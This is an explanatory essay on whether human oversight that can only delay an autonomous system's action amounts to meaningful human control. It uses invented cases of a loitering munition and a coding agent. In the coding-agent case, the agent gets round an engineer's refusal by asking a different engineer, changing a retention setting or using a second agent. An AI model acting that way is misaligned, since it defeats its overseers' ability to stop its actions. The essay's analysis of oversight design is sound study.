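# Human oversight that can only postpone an AI system's action, and whether it counts as control

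## What it means for oversight only to postpone an action

Human oversight of an autonomous system means that people supervise a machine that can carry out tasks without step-by-step instruction, and that they have some power over what it does. The machine may be a weapon that searches for targets by itself, or an AI agent, which is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions such as running code or sending messages. Supervisors usually assume they can stop an action for good, and often they can. In some arrangements, however, they can delay an action, perhaps by a minute or a week, but cannot prevent it. This is called postponement-only oversight.

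Oversight that can only postpone an action is easy to miss because it resembles control from the outside. A supervisor whose objections only delay the system's action still sits at the console, has a button marked "stop", and appears in the records as the person in charge. The dispute is over whether that supervisor has meaningful human control, meaning control good enough for people to direct, and answer for, what an autonomous system does.

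### Gates, vetoes and loops

At an approval gate, a system must wait for a person's consent before acting. A veto is a person's power to forbid an action that would otherwise go ahead. A veto window is a limited time in which a person can object before the system acts by default. If the supervisor is away and doesn't respond, a system at an approval gate keeps waiting, but a system with a veto window acts when the time is up.

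Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, placed both arrangements on a five-level scale, from a human who deliberates before any attack to a weapon that attacks with no human involvement. The approval gate is level three, and the veto window, with its "restricted time to veto", is level four. He rejected both. He argued that operators at an approval gate fall into automation bias, trusting the computer's suggestion and no longer looking for evidence against it. A short veto window, he argued, makes the bias worse. It also means that the attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, which he thought undermines the presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adopted the scale with small changes. An important one here is that their level-four supervisor "retains the power to override its choices and abort the attack",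 with no time limit.

Military writers more often describe the person's place relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a system selects a target and engages it. As Wood (2026) uses the terms, a human in the loop has a direct role in the system's decisions. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can override it at any point. When humans are off the loop, nobody can guide or override the system once it is deployed. By these definitions, an approval gate puts a person in the loop and a standing veto puts them on it. With a veto window, the supervisor is on the loop until the window closes and off it afterwards.

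The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators can step in and terminate an engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though the machine may control functions such as the timing of fire. The human therefore decides whether to strike a target, even if the machine controls when. Oversight that can only postpone an action reverses these roles, since the human can delay the action but not prevent it.

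These definitions are as of January 2023 and may change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, starts from the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons", and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. Practice may also be changing. A Bloomberg report, carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 that foresees a move from humans who initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If that move happens, much will depend on what a monitor's objection can accomplish. The labels above cover who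 has a say before or during a single action, but not how long an objection remains in force.

### Two cases

The rest of this discussion uses two invented cases. In one, an operator supervises a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until its sensors identify a target and then dives onto it. At 14:05 the munition matches a parked lorry to its profile of a missile launcher and begins to attack. The operator doubts the match and calls off the attack. The munition climbs and resumes its search with the same target profile and an hour of fuel left, and at 14:17 it finds the same lorry again.

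In the other case, a company asks a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software, to cut the company's storage costs. The agent plans to delete an old customer database, among other steps. It needs consent for the deletion, so it sends a request, which the engineer on duty refuses. The agent still has its task, and the next day it requests the same deletion when a different engineer is on duty.

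Some real rules work like the gate in the database case. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that Pentagon guidance in force since September 2026 requires humans to review and approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions. Such a rule determines whose consent a change needs. Whether a refusal still holds at the next request depends on other design choices.

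### Preventing, altering and postponing

An overseer can prevent, alter or postpone an action. Preventing an action means ensuring that it never happens. The operator could do this by removing the lorry from the set of permitted targets or by ordering the munition home, and the engineer could do it by revoking the agent's permission to delete the database. Altering an action means letting it go ahead in a different form. For example, the munition attacks another vehicle, or the agent copies the database to an archive before deleting it. Postponing an action means delaying it without otherwise changing it.

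The overseer's intention does not determine which of the three has occurred. The operator at 14:05 may well have meant to forbid an attack permanently, but she prevented one for only twelve minutes, because her command ended one attack and left in place the target profile, search area and fuel that had produced it. The engineer's refusal likewise blocked only one request, and the agent kept the same task and the same reasons for the deletion. Neither supervisor had a binding refusal, which is one that stays in force when the system proposes the same action again or seeks it by another route.

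The boundaries between the three can shift. If the operator calls off every attack until the munition runs out of fuel, her delays add up to prevention, at least for that munition. If the lorry's driver walks away at 14:10, the postponed attack destroys the same lorry but kills one person fewer, so the delay has changed the result. The coding agent has no fuel to run out, and its task stays open until someone closes it, so a series of refusals has no natural end at which delay becomes prevention. "Never" therefore has to refer to a stated period, such as the length of a mission or the life of a task, and the same hold can count as prevention over an hour and as postponement over a month. A later section takes up the harder problem of whether the strike at 14:17 is even the same action as the one called off at 14:05.

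### How a veto becomes a delay

Few designers would deliberately build a veto that only delays an action, but a nominal veto can become one in four ways. A single system may combine them.

If the supervisor stays silent because she is busy, has lost the connection or cannot decide, the system proceeds when the timer runs out. The window has then only delayed the action by its own length. Less obviously, an objection can also expire. Suppose pressing "hold" suspends the munition's attack for ten minutes and then restarts the countdown. Even if the supervisor uses this power correctly and in time, the attack still follows unless she presses "hold" again during every new countdown for as long as the munition flies.

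An approval gate does not open when a timer runs out, but a system can get past it by proposing the action again until someone agrees. This can happen without any strategy for getting around the reviewers, because an agent with the same task and the same information will tend to arrive at the same plan. Each refusal blocks only one request, so a single approval is enough for the action to go ahead. If each reviewer, judging independently, has a one in ten chance of approving the deletion, the chance that seven requests in a row are all refused is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 per cent. By the seventh day, the database has therefore more likely than not been deleted. If reviewers can see earlier refusals and give them weight, their judgments are no longer independent and the risk falls.

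The same result can also come about by another route. After the engineer refuses the deletion command, the agent changes a retention setting so that the records expire overnight, or a second agent with its own permissions clears the disk. In the weapons case, the munition passes the lorry's position to an artillery battery. The overseer's refusal blocks only the path it covers. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points to this sort of gap when it argues that presence in the loop is not enough for control, since a person may fully influence some parts of a causal chain but have no influence over parts that matter more morally.

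Finally, a person with more authority can overrule the objector. A commander orders the strike that the operator called off, or the head of engineering approves the deletion. Organisations often design their procedures to allow this. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a Pentagon memorandum of September 2026 on approvals for counter-drone equipment. Under it, any rejected request must carry a signed explanation and go to a joint task force, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. If an approving office has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office, so an unanswered request is escalated rather than treated as approved. The memorandum covers fielding equipment, not individual attacks, so it is only an analogy, but it shows how an institution can make a refusal one step in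 a longer procedure.

Overruling differs from the other three in that a human makes the final decision. The operator can no longer veto the action, but the commander who overrules her may have considered the case carefully and may be ready to answer for the decision. When a timer expires, the action can proceed without anyone having decided that it should. One person's inability to prevent an action therefore does not show that nobody could prevent it.

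### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on the law of weapons. The British government had told Parliament that weapon systems would always be under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note was less firm. It described going from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and said the step could be legal. Article 36 replied that some human always sets the parameters of a mission, so requiring "human control" without further qualification excludes almost nothing. It called instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with at least three requirements: adequate information for the operator and the planners, a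 positive action by a human to initiate the attack, and accountability for the outcome.

The demand for a positive action rules out the veto window, in which an attack can begin because nobody did anything. It does not obviously rule out repeated attempts. The second engineer acts positively when she approves the deletion, and she may be well informed and ready to answer for it. The reference to individual attacks also leaves room for two readings. If the attacks at 14:05 and 14:17 are counted separately, the operator controlled the first, since she ended it, and whether she controlled the second is a new question. If they are counted as one strike, she only delayed it. In any case, the phrase "meaningful human control" soon lost this qualification. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research noted in its 2014 paper *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*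 that the phrase was entering circulation without it, so people might mean control over attacks, whole weapon systems or their critical functions.

Vagueness probably helped the phrase "meaningful human control" to spread. By May 2014 it was a major theme of the UN talks on autonomous weapons, according to Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), which warned that without a definition it could become an empty platitude. Heather Roff, who helped to develop the idea, recalls in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, privately called it a "political concept" meant to bring states to the negotiating table. She holds that the control consists of processes and rules made by people, and that the idea never called for direct physical control over weapons. Yet one premise of her 2016 paper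 with Moyes, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, is that a human who merely presses "fire" when a computer prompts them to, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

That worry has little to do with weapons as such, which is the main reason the phrase spread. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that transport accidents, medical practice and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do, and their account was meant for autonomous systems in general. Wood finds the concept used in medicine, driverless vehicles and AI research more broadly, even as the UN negotiators have moved to the wording "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

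Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, and much of the later philosophical debate starts from them. The tracking condition requires that a system's behaviour respond to the relevant human moral reasons. The tracing condition requires that a system's actions be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

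Neither condition covers when an action happens. The operator above the road may understand her munition thoroughly and accept that others will hold her responsible for what it hits, and the munition did respond to her for twelve minutes from 14:05. The engineer can say the same of the agent, which left the database alone for a day. The conditions therefore leave open who controls an action when the overseer can change only its timing.

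## The view that control is responsiveness to human reasons

The tracking condition comes from the philosophy of free will. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted an account of control that would let people be responsible for what a machine does without steering it moment by moment. They turned to compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes, such as genes or upbringing. Compatibilists look at the kind of process that produced an action, and such a process can run partly through a machine. If responsibility required a human power that escapes causation, handing a decision to a machine might remove responsibility.

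### Guidance control

The theory they adapted is from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action only if they have guidance control over it, which means that the action comes from the person's own reasons-responsive mechanism. The mechanism is whatever process leads up to the action, such as deliberation. It is reasons-responsive if, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it would recognise strong reasons for or against acting and lead the person to behave accordingly. (The word "own" is the source of the tracing condition.)

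A person with agoraphobia may see somebody in the street who needs help, agree that he ought to go out, and still stay indoors. The process that keeps him in belongs to his own mind, but it is hardly sensitive to the moral reasons he accepts, so Fischer and Ravizza excuse him. As Veluwenkamp (2022) reads them, a person is responsible only if the process behind his action would lead him to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and to act on them in at least some. A stricter standard would excuse almost every wrongdoer, since people who do wrong have usually failed to act on a good reason.

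The definition depends on what the mechanism would do if the reasons were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that the person need not be able to bring about these alternative scenarios. The scenarios only help to establish that the mechanism has "some actually operative dispositional feature", a phrase they take from Fischer and Ravizza. Similarly, a glass in a locked cabinet is fragile because it would break if it fell, even if nobody can reach it. Guidance control therefore doesn't include regulative control, the power to bring about either of two alternatives.

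This point helps defenders of postponement-only oversight, because an operator's inability to prevent a strike does not by itself put the strike outside meaningful human control. Control depends on how the process that leads to the strike is disposed to behave, and the operator's button is only one part of that process.

### The "if it were otherwise" test

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that when people act through an autonomous system, the mechanism behind the action includes the machine, its interfaces and its operators. To define responsiveness for such a mixed mechanism, they borrowed from Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), which treats knowledge as belief that tracks the truth.

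In one of their examples, a viewer leaves the room during a tennis final while Federer is close to beating Nadal. She comes back, sees Federer serve for the match, and switches off, sure that he is this year's champion. Rain had in fact stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final between the same two players. Play later resumed and Federer won. The viewer's belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but she doesn't know that he is the champion, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost. Under Nozick's test, a person knows something only if she wouldn't believe it if it were false, and would still believe it in other situations where it is true.

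The test has two parts when applied to a weapon. First, the system must track the relevant facts, so that it would detect children at the target if, and only if, they were there. Second, it must track the moral reasons of the relevant people and put them into effect. Suppose the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, who could be legitimate targets. If that changes what the people in charge have reason to do, the system's behaviour should change too.

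Good results don't prove that a system is tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave correct answers, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. They also accept that tracking is a matter of degree. Many systems are probabilistic, so people must decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

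### Temporary and lasting objections

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not discuss holds or postponed actions, and neither does Veluwenkamp, so applying the test to them means going beyond what these authors wrote. One way to do so is to split it into two conditionals about an action that the system has a task to perform:

- If there were no sufficient reason against the action, the system would perform it.
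- If there were a sufficient reason against the action, the system would not perform it for as long as that reason held.

Whether postponement counts as control depends on the added words "for as long as that reason held". An objection is temporary if the reason for it will stop applying within the period that matters, such as the length of a mission, and lasting if the reason applies throughout that period.

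Suppose the vehicle below the munition really is a missile launcher, and the operator calls off the attack at 14:05 because a family is walking past. By 14:17 the family has gone, and the attack that follows is fully consistent with her objection, because she needed only a delay. Now suppose the vehicle is a timber lorry. It is not a lawful target at either time, so an attack at 14:17 disregards the reason against it just as an attack at 14:05 would have.

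In the original case, the operator only doubts the match. That doubt is a reason to wait until better evidence arrives, however long that takes. The munition returns with the same sensors and target profile, and nobody has learned anything new about the lorry. The second attack therefore fails the test even if the lorry turns out to be a launcher, because the match would be correct only by luck, as the tennis viewer's belief was.

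A hold of fixed length has a similar defect. If pressing "hold" suspends the attack for ten minutes and the family leaves after eight, the family is unharmed. But the munition would also have attacked after ten minutes if the family had stayed. Its behaviour depends on elapsed time, much as the classifier's depended on snow. For the munition to track the reason, the hold would have to continue until a person or a sensor had established that the family was gone.

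A system can also wait too long. If the operator's objection is temporary but her command bans the attack for the whole mission, the system fails the first conditional. The launcher may be about to fire on a town, and the munition can no longer respond to the reasons its commander sent it. The tracking condition therefore supports a refusal that lasts as long as the reason for it, and does not generally favor binding refusals over delays.

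The database works the same way, with one complication. The engineer might refuse the deletion because a backup is still copying the records. That objection is temporary, so the right response is a new request the next day, once the backup has finished. Or she might refuse because the law requires the company to keep the records for seven years, an objection that outlasts the agent's task. Even then, the second request is not yet a failure, because it deletes nothing and the engineers are part of the system. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) say explicitly in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* that the people in a system can supply its responsiveness, so the device need not understand reasons. If the second engineer sees the earlier refusal and the grounds for it and also refuses, the system as a whole has tracked the reason.

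If the reviewer approves the deletion because nobody told her about the seven-year rule, the system has not tracked that rule. It also fails to track the rule in the case of the series of reviewers who each have a one in ten chance of approving the deletion whatever the law says. Whether the records survive then depends on how many reviewers the request has passed through, not on the duty to keep them.

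The test also covers other routes to the same result. The engineer refused one command, but her reason was about the records, and changing a retention setting so that they expire overnight would also destroy them. An agent that stops the command and then changes the setting has responded to her refusal but not to her reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly distinguish causal control from the rational control that grounds responsibility. A person under the influence of a phobia still has causal control over his behaviour, and the operator who pressed "abort" had it for twelve minutes.

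### Whether any change in behaviour is enough

A defender of postponement-only oversight might reply that the operator did change the munition's behaviour, since it struck at 14:17 instead of 14:05. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe tracking as covariation between a system's behaviour and human reasons, and the time of an attack is surely part of a weapon's behaviour. On this weak reading, any difference a person's reasons make to the system is enough for tracking.

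The weak reading admits almost any design. A munition that attacked sooner whenever somebody objected would qualify, because its behaviour would covary with the operator's reasons. So would one that sounded a chime before every disputed strike. To exclude such designs, the view must require behaviour to change in the direction the reason supports. The authors' wording suggests this requirement, since they refer to a person's moral reasons for "carrying out X or omitting X". Mecacci and Santoni de Sio likewise write of reasons to act "or refrain from acting". A reason for leaving the timber lorry alone does not support attacking it later.

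The defender can still reply that the answer depends on what X is. The munition omitted X if X is "attack the lorry at 14:05", but only delayed it if X is "attack the lorry". Neither paper specifies how finely to describe an action, but the operator's reason for objecting is some guide. An attack on a timber lorry is unlawful whatever the time of day, so an operator who objects because it is unlawful is objecting to the attack under the broader description. An operator who objects because a family is walking past is objecting to an attack at that moment.

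A stronger argument for leniency is that guidance control doesn't require a mechanism to act on every good reason. The verdict depends on a range of cases, so one disregarded objection doesn't put a weapon outside human control, just as one selfish act doesn't show that a person is incapable of acting well. Suppose the munition permanently abandons a target when it detects a red cross emblem, or when headquarters removes the target from the list, and only the local operator's command expires. Some reasons would then lead it to refrain altogether, and it might pass the test overall while failing in the case of the lorry.

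That defence does not apply to a design in which nobody's reasons can do more than delay the action. Such a system is like a person with an addiction who can put off the next dose by an hour but can never skip it. He is sensitive to reasons in a way, but they never lead him to skip the dose, even when that is what they most plainly support. The people who deploy a weapon also cannot assume that lasting reasons would stop it, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive. Somebody would have to show that such reasons do stop it across a suitable range of cases.

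They add that people can improve tracking by changing a system's surroundings. A self-driving car that handles cyclists badly may still be under meaningful human control if it has a lane to itself. Similarly, if a commander confines the munition to an area without civilian traffic, the operator will have fewer occasions for a lasting objection, and the weakness of her veto will matter less.

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu 2025) sets a more demanding standard. It holds that human choices must truly shape the ultimate outcome of an AI system, and that a design which blocks those choices from taking effect undermines meaningful human control. If a doctor disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion, for instance, the tool must let the doctor change it and then implement the change. The operator above the timber lorry fails this standard, as she fails the tracking test. But the two tests can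 give different results when the overseer is wrong. If she forbids an attack on a real launcher that threatens a town, Liu and Xu's standard requires her decision to take effect, whereas tracking may favour the attack, because it requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons even if the overseer has not recognised them.

### "Not now" and "not at all"

People usually have several reasons at once for what they do, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arranged these reasons on a scale by how close they are to the action. A proximal reason is simple and concerns a particular piece of behaviour, such as a driver's intention to brake. A distal reason is more general, such as the plan to get home safely. The norms of a society, including its traffic laws, are more distal still. A single turn of the wheel can respond to reasons all along the scale.

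They applied the scale to a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise. The car responded well to proximal reasons, since it would have slowed if the driver had braked in time. It failed to respond to his more distal intention to arrive without an accident. For example, it had no function to slow down gradually and stop in the emergency lane after he had ignored several warnings to take the wheel. They concluded that more automation can mean more human control, provided it makes the system respond to reasons that the person at the controls is not acting on at that moment.

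Postponement-only oversight can produce the same pattern. The munition responds at once to "not now", and would do so every time over an hour of separate holds, but it doesn't respond to "not at all". A log that recorded only whether each hold had worked would show no failures, even on the day the munition destroyed the timber lorry.

The proximal and distal scale differs from the distinction between temporary and lasting objections, although the two often coincide. The norm against harming civilians is distal, and it produces a temporary objection when a family walks past a launcher and a lasting one when the only vehicle on the road is civilian. A slow response is not in itself a failure. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a vehicle on Mars that follows every instruction from Earth, but about 14 minutes late because of the distance, and they hold that this lag does not affect the scale.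 The vehicle's late response lasts, unlike the munition's prompt response, which lapsed.

As an illustration, they offered a simple rule for conflicting reasons, under which the system responds to the most proximal reason available unless that reason conflicts with a more distal one. In one of their examples, a man driving home comes across a crash and tries to accelerate past it. His car overrides him, pulls over and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home without stopping. They didn't insist on this ordering, and said that another policy might give drivers more freedom. Researchers are still studying how to build such priorities into real vehicles. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Delft, takes up this question.

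John's story shows that it may be right for an overseer to be unable to prevent an action. Suppose data protection law requires the company to erase the customer database by the end of the month, and the engineer keeps refusing because she finds the old records convenient. An agent that lets her postpone the deletion until the deadline, and then deletes the database, gives some weight to her wishes and more to the law. Under the rule just described, she ought to be able only to postpone the deletion. The operator's case differs because the more distal reason, the law against attacking civilian vehicles, supports her.

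With AI agents, the gap between proximal and distal reasons can develop gradually. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting, the decision is defensible on its own, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. Over a week, however, the agent declines a disproportionate share of students' requests for supervision, which tend to come at short notice, although the leader regards mentoring as one of her main duties. The paper proposes that she set out in advance a "normative agenda" of purposes, limits, considerations and conditions for referring a matter back to her, and revise it after inspecting what the agent has done.

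The proposal suggests a way to make a refusal last. If the engineer only refuses a request, the agent starts the next day with the same reasons. If the refusal also adds "customer records must be kept for seven years" to the agenda, the agent's reasons change, and they now apply to the retention setting as much as to the delete command. Baum and colleagues point out that an agenda has no force unless some mechanism makes the agent responsive to it, whether through training or through limits on what it can do. Their example is a thought experiment, so it can't show how reliably such mechanisms work.

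### Whose reasons, and which kind

So far this section has treated the operator's and the engineer's reasons as the human reasons that matter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system may be under meaningful human control without always tracking its operator's reasons, if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other people along the chain, such as designers, programmers or lawmakers. On this view, a weapon could be under meaningful human control even if the operator supervising it had no veto, so in principle it could also be under such control if the operator could only delay it.

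This allowance makes the account flexible but also easy to satisfy. Somebody designed the munition to resume its attack after a hold, presumably for a reason, and the munition tracks that reason perfectly. Only the word "relevant" keeps every design from satisfying the account, and the authors concede that deciding whose reasons are relevant is a moral question on which people can disagree. The reasons need not be good. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, they argue, the weapon still satisfies the tracking condition because it responds to her reasons. By that standard, a munition that strikes the timber lorry at 14:17 might be under the control of a commander who wanted the lorry destroyed regardless, though it would not be under the operator's control.

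Veluwenkamp also asked what kind of thing a reason is. A motivating reason is what moves somebody to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. A woman who takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Writers on tracking had mostly described reasons as intentions and plans, which are motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argued that this cannot be right, because people under hypnosis or driven by addiction also act on their beliefs and desires. They fail to respond to the good reasons they have for stopping. A theory that excuses them must therefore be about normative reasons, and so must a theory of control built on it.

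If he is right, whether an objection is temporary or lasting depends on the facts, not on what the objector thinks. The engineer may refuse to allow the deletion only because she believes a backup is running, unaware that the law requires the company to keep the records. She expects her objection to end by morning, but the normative reason against deletion lasts for years. An agent that obtains her consent the next day has followed her reasoning and still failed the test. The operator may make the opposite mistake and permanently forbid an attack to which there is only a temporary objection.

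This makes the condition harder for an operator to apply. A system that sets aside a person's objection because it judges that the facts are against it may be tracking normative reasons or may have misread the facts, and the two cases look the same to the operator. Until there is good evidence that the system judges such matters better than its overseers do, a refusal that stays in force until a person reviews it seems the safer design. The argument for that design rests on uncertainty, however, and does not follow from the tracking condition.

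Veluwenkamp also found that normative reasons are poorly suited to one purpose of the condition, which is to help identify who is responsible. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. The fact that an attack would kill a lorry driver would then be as much the designer's reason as the operator's, and tracking it would not connect the outcome to either of them in particular. Baum and colleagues reply that a reason can belong to a particular person because of her role. A confidentiality rule, for example, binds the research leader as a member of her institution, so the reason the agent tracks is hers. They accept that this limits their account to cases where someone has such a role.

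Veluwenkamp considered three responses. The first is to deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which means rejecting several widely held moral theories. The second is to return to motivating reasons and give up the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. The third, which he thought the most plausible, is to assign responsibility using only the tracing condition and not the tracking condition. On this last view, even if a munition responded to every relevant reason and waited exactly as long as each required, its behaviour would not determine whether the operator is answerable for the strike.

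## The view that control needs a person who understands and answers for the system

If Veluwenkamp's preferred response is right, the tracing condition has to determine who is responsible for the strike independently of the tracking condition, so the focus is on the people around the munition rather than the munition itself. A weapon might respond well to every relevant reason and still fail the tracing condition because no one behind it both knows what it can do and accepts having to answer for it.

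### From owning a decision to answering for a machine

Under Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition, guidance control requires a mechanism that is the person's own. They needed this condition to deal with manipulation. A brainwashed man may weigh reasons as flexibly as anyone else, but the process that moves him is not really his. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarise the theory, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. To do so, they must believe, on suitable evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may judge them for those effects. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets the condition and cannot blame the coin for the result.

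Philosophers use "tracing" for the related idea that responsibility for an outcome can depend on an earlier choice. A drunk driver who causes a crash may be unable to control the car at the time, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Tracing can also clear the driver. If somebody secretly drugged his tea, the person who drugged it is responsible for the crash.

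In the drunk-driving case, one person acts at two times. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea to cases in which several people and a machine produce the outcome together. Their tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of what the system does.

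The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, which leaves a responsibility gap. The munition could produce the same gap. Its programmers might know that it resumes its search after an abort but consider attacks the operator's responsibility, while the operator expects to answer for attacks but believes that an abort is final.

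Training would close this gap. Once the operator knows that the munition will resume its search, she meets both requirements as well as anyone could, but she still cannot save the lorry.

### The remark about prevention

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted tracing to do more than identify someone to blame after an accident. They wrote that it requires people, somewhere in the system's design or use, who are "capable and motivated to take active steps to prevent unwanted outcomes". Their definition of tracing mentions only understanding, but this explanation of its purpose includes the power to prevent those outcomes.

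That is awkward for a theory based on guidance control, which does not require a person to have alternatives. Someone who can prevent a strike has an alternative to letting it happen. If every system under meaningful human control needs such a person, the theory seems to require some regulative control, the kind that does involve alternatives.

Reading "capable" as "competent" would soften the conflict. Elsewhere, the paper calls for people who are "technically and psychologically capable of complying with their tasks", and the trained operator meets that standard, since she notices the lorry, doubts the match and presses the button in time. But if her task is only to delay attacks, doing it perfectly won't protect a timber lorry that stays where it is.

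The two claims are better read as being about different questions. Fischer and Ravizza asked when a person is responsible for something they did, and held that a lack of alternatives need not excuse that person. The remark about prevention concerns how to organise people and machines so that fewer bad things happen. An organisation can need someone who can stop a strike even if responsibility for a single act does not depend on being able to stop it.

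Guidance control does not make the operator responsible for the strike at 14:17 either. It applies to people who act from their own reasons, and the strike resulted from a target profile, a search area and a decision to launch, not from her reasons. It also went against the one decision she made. An operator who privately wanted the lorry destroyed and kept silent would be a harder case, which belongs with the general dispute about responsibility for unavoidable outcomes. The next section covers that dispute.

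### Somebody else, or some earlier time

The tracing condition requires only one suitable person somewhere in the system's design or use, and the remark about prevention does not require the overseer to be the one who can prevent the outcome. Suppose the commander can recall the munition by radio. Twelve minutes is then enough time for the operator to report her doubt and for the commander to act on it, so the chain includes someone who can prevent the strike.

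This works only if the person with the power to stop the action learns of the objection in time. If the operator has a reason to stop the attack but cannot reach the commander, who has the power to stop it, her objection does not protect the lorry. The database could be lost in the same way if the head of engineering, who can revoke the agent's permission at any time, learns about refusals only from a monthly summary. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not discuss this problem, but their reason for wanting both kinds of understanding in one person seems to apply to power and information too.

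In some designs nobody can prevent the strike once the system is running, so any power to prevent it must have existed earlier, as the drunk driver's did. The commander might also be able to call off only one attack at a time.

Van den Hoven had worked on a similar case in aviation, where pilots about to collide with another aircraft normally defer to an automatic collision avoidance system but can override it. He argued that a pilot should check before entering the cockpit, or have somebody else check, whether the equipment will let him do what he ought to do. A pilot who skips this check may later be "locked-in", unable to avoid a collision, and his responsibility then traces back to that omission. If he could not have discovered the problem, responsibility may trace to the designers or inspectors. On this view, designers have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

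The operator could likewise have asked, before her shift, what happens after an abort. If the answer was in the manual and she never looked, she is partly responsible for being surprised at 14:17. If the manual describes the button as "cancel attack", whoever wrote or approved that description bears more of the responsibility. The engineer who joined the on-call rota last week, long after the company deployed the agent, may have made no earlier choice that anyone could trace the loss of the database to.

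Control exercised earlier is also limited to what people knew at the time. At launch, the commander could not have known about this lorry, but he could have known that the profile sometimes matches lorries and that an abort lasts only until the munition finds its target again. That is enough to make him responsible for taking the risk of hitting civilian vehicles. But deciding whether to take that risk is less control than being able to stop the munition from hitting this lorry after somebody has noticed the mistake.

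Roorda, whose argument Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, held that a weapon can remain under sufficient control with no operator at the attack stage, provided that its commanders followed a proper targeting procedure such as NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control need not be close to the attack in time or space, but they doubt that commanders today understand such weapons well enough. They cite former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before deployment, including whether the staff could deactivate the weapon immediately if conditions required it. That question matters most here, and a general who answers "yes" because the weapon has an abort button may be wrong.

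When the operator could only delay the strike, the commander answers for it if he launched the munition knowing how it treats an abort, and the designers answer for it if they hid that behaviour or made it hard to discover. A case that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from the philosopher Frances Kamm supports looking beyond the operator. A captain tells a visitor called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and says that he will shoot them all if Jim refuses. Kamm traces responsibility to the captain, who created the choice, and not to Jim. Somebody else likewise limited the operator's options to an attack now or an attack later. Her claim to be excused is stronger than Jim's, because pressing the button harms nobody and he has no such innocent option.

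### Responsibility no larger than control

Engineers need something more specific than "at least one person". Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed that a person's responsibility should be commensurate with their ability and authority to control the system. Authority is what the arrangement entitles a person to do. Ability covers skill, and also information, tools and time. A car that alerts its driver to danger at the last second, for example, leaves her authority intact and takes away most of her ability. Following earlier work by Flemisch, they put the three in an order:

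ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they are able to do, and responsibility only for what they have authority to do. Final authority without ability is not enough for control. For example, a manager might sign off on an AI system's hiring recommendations without really assessing the candidates.

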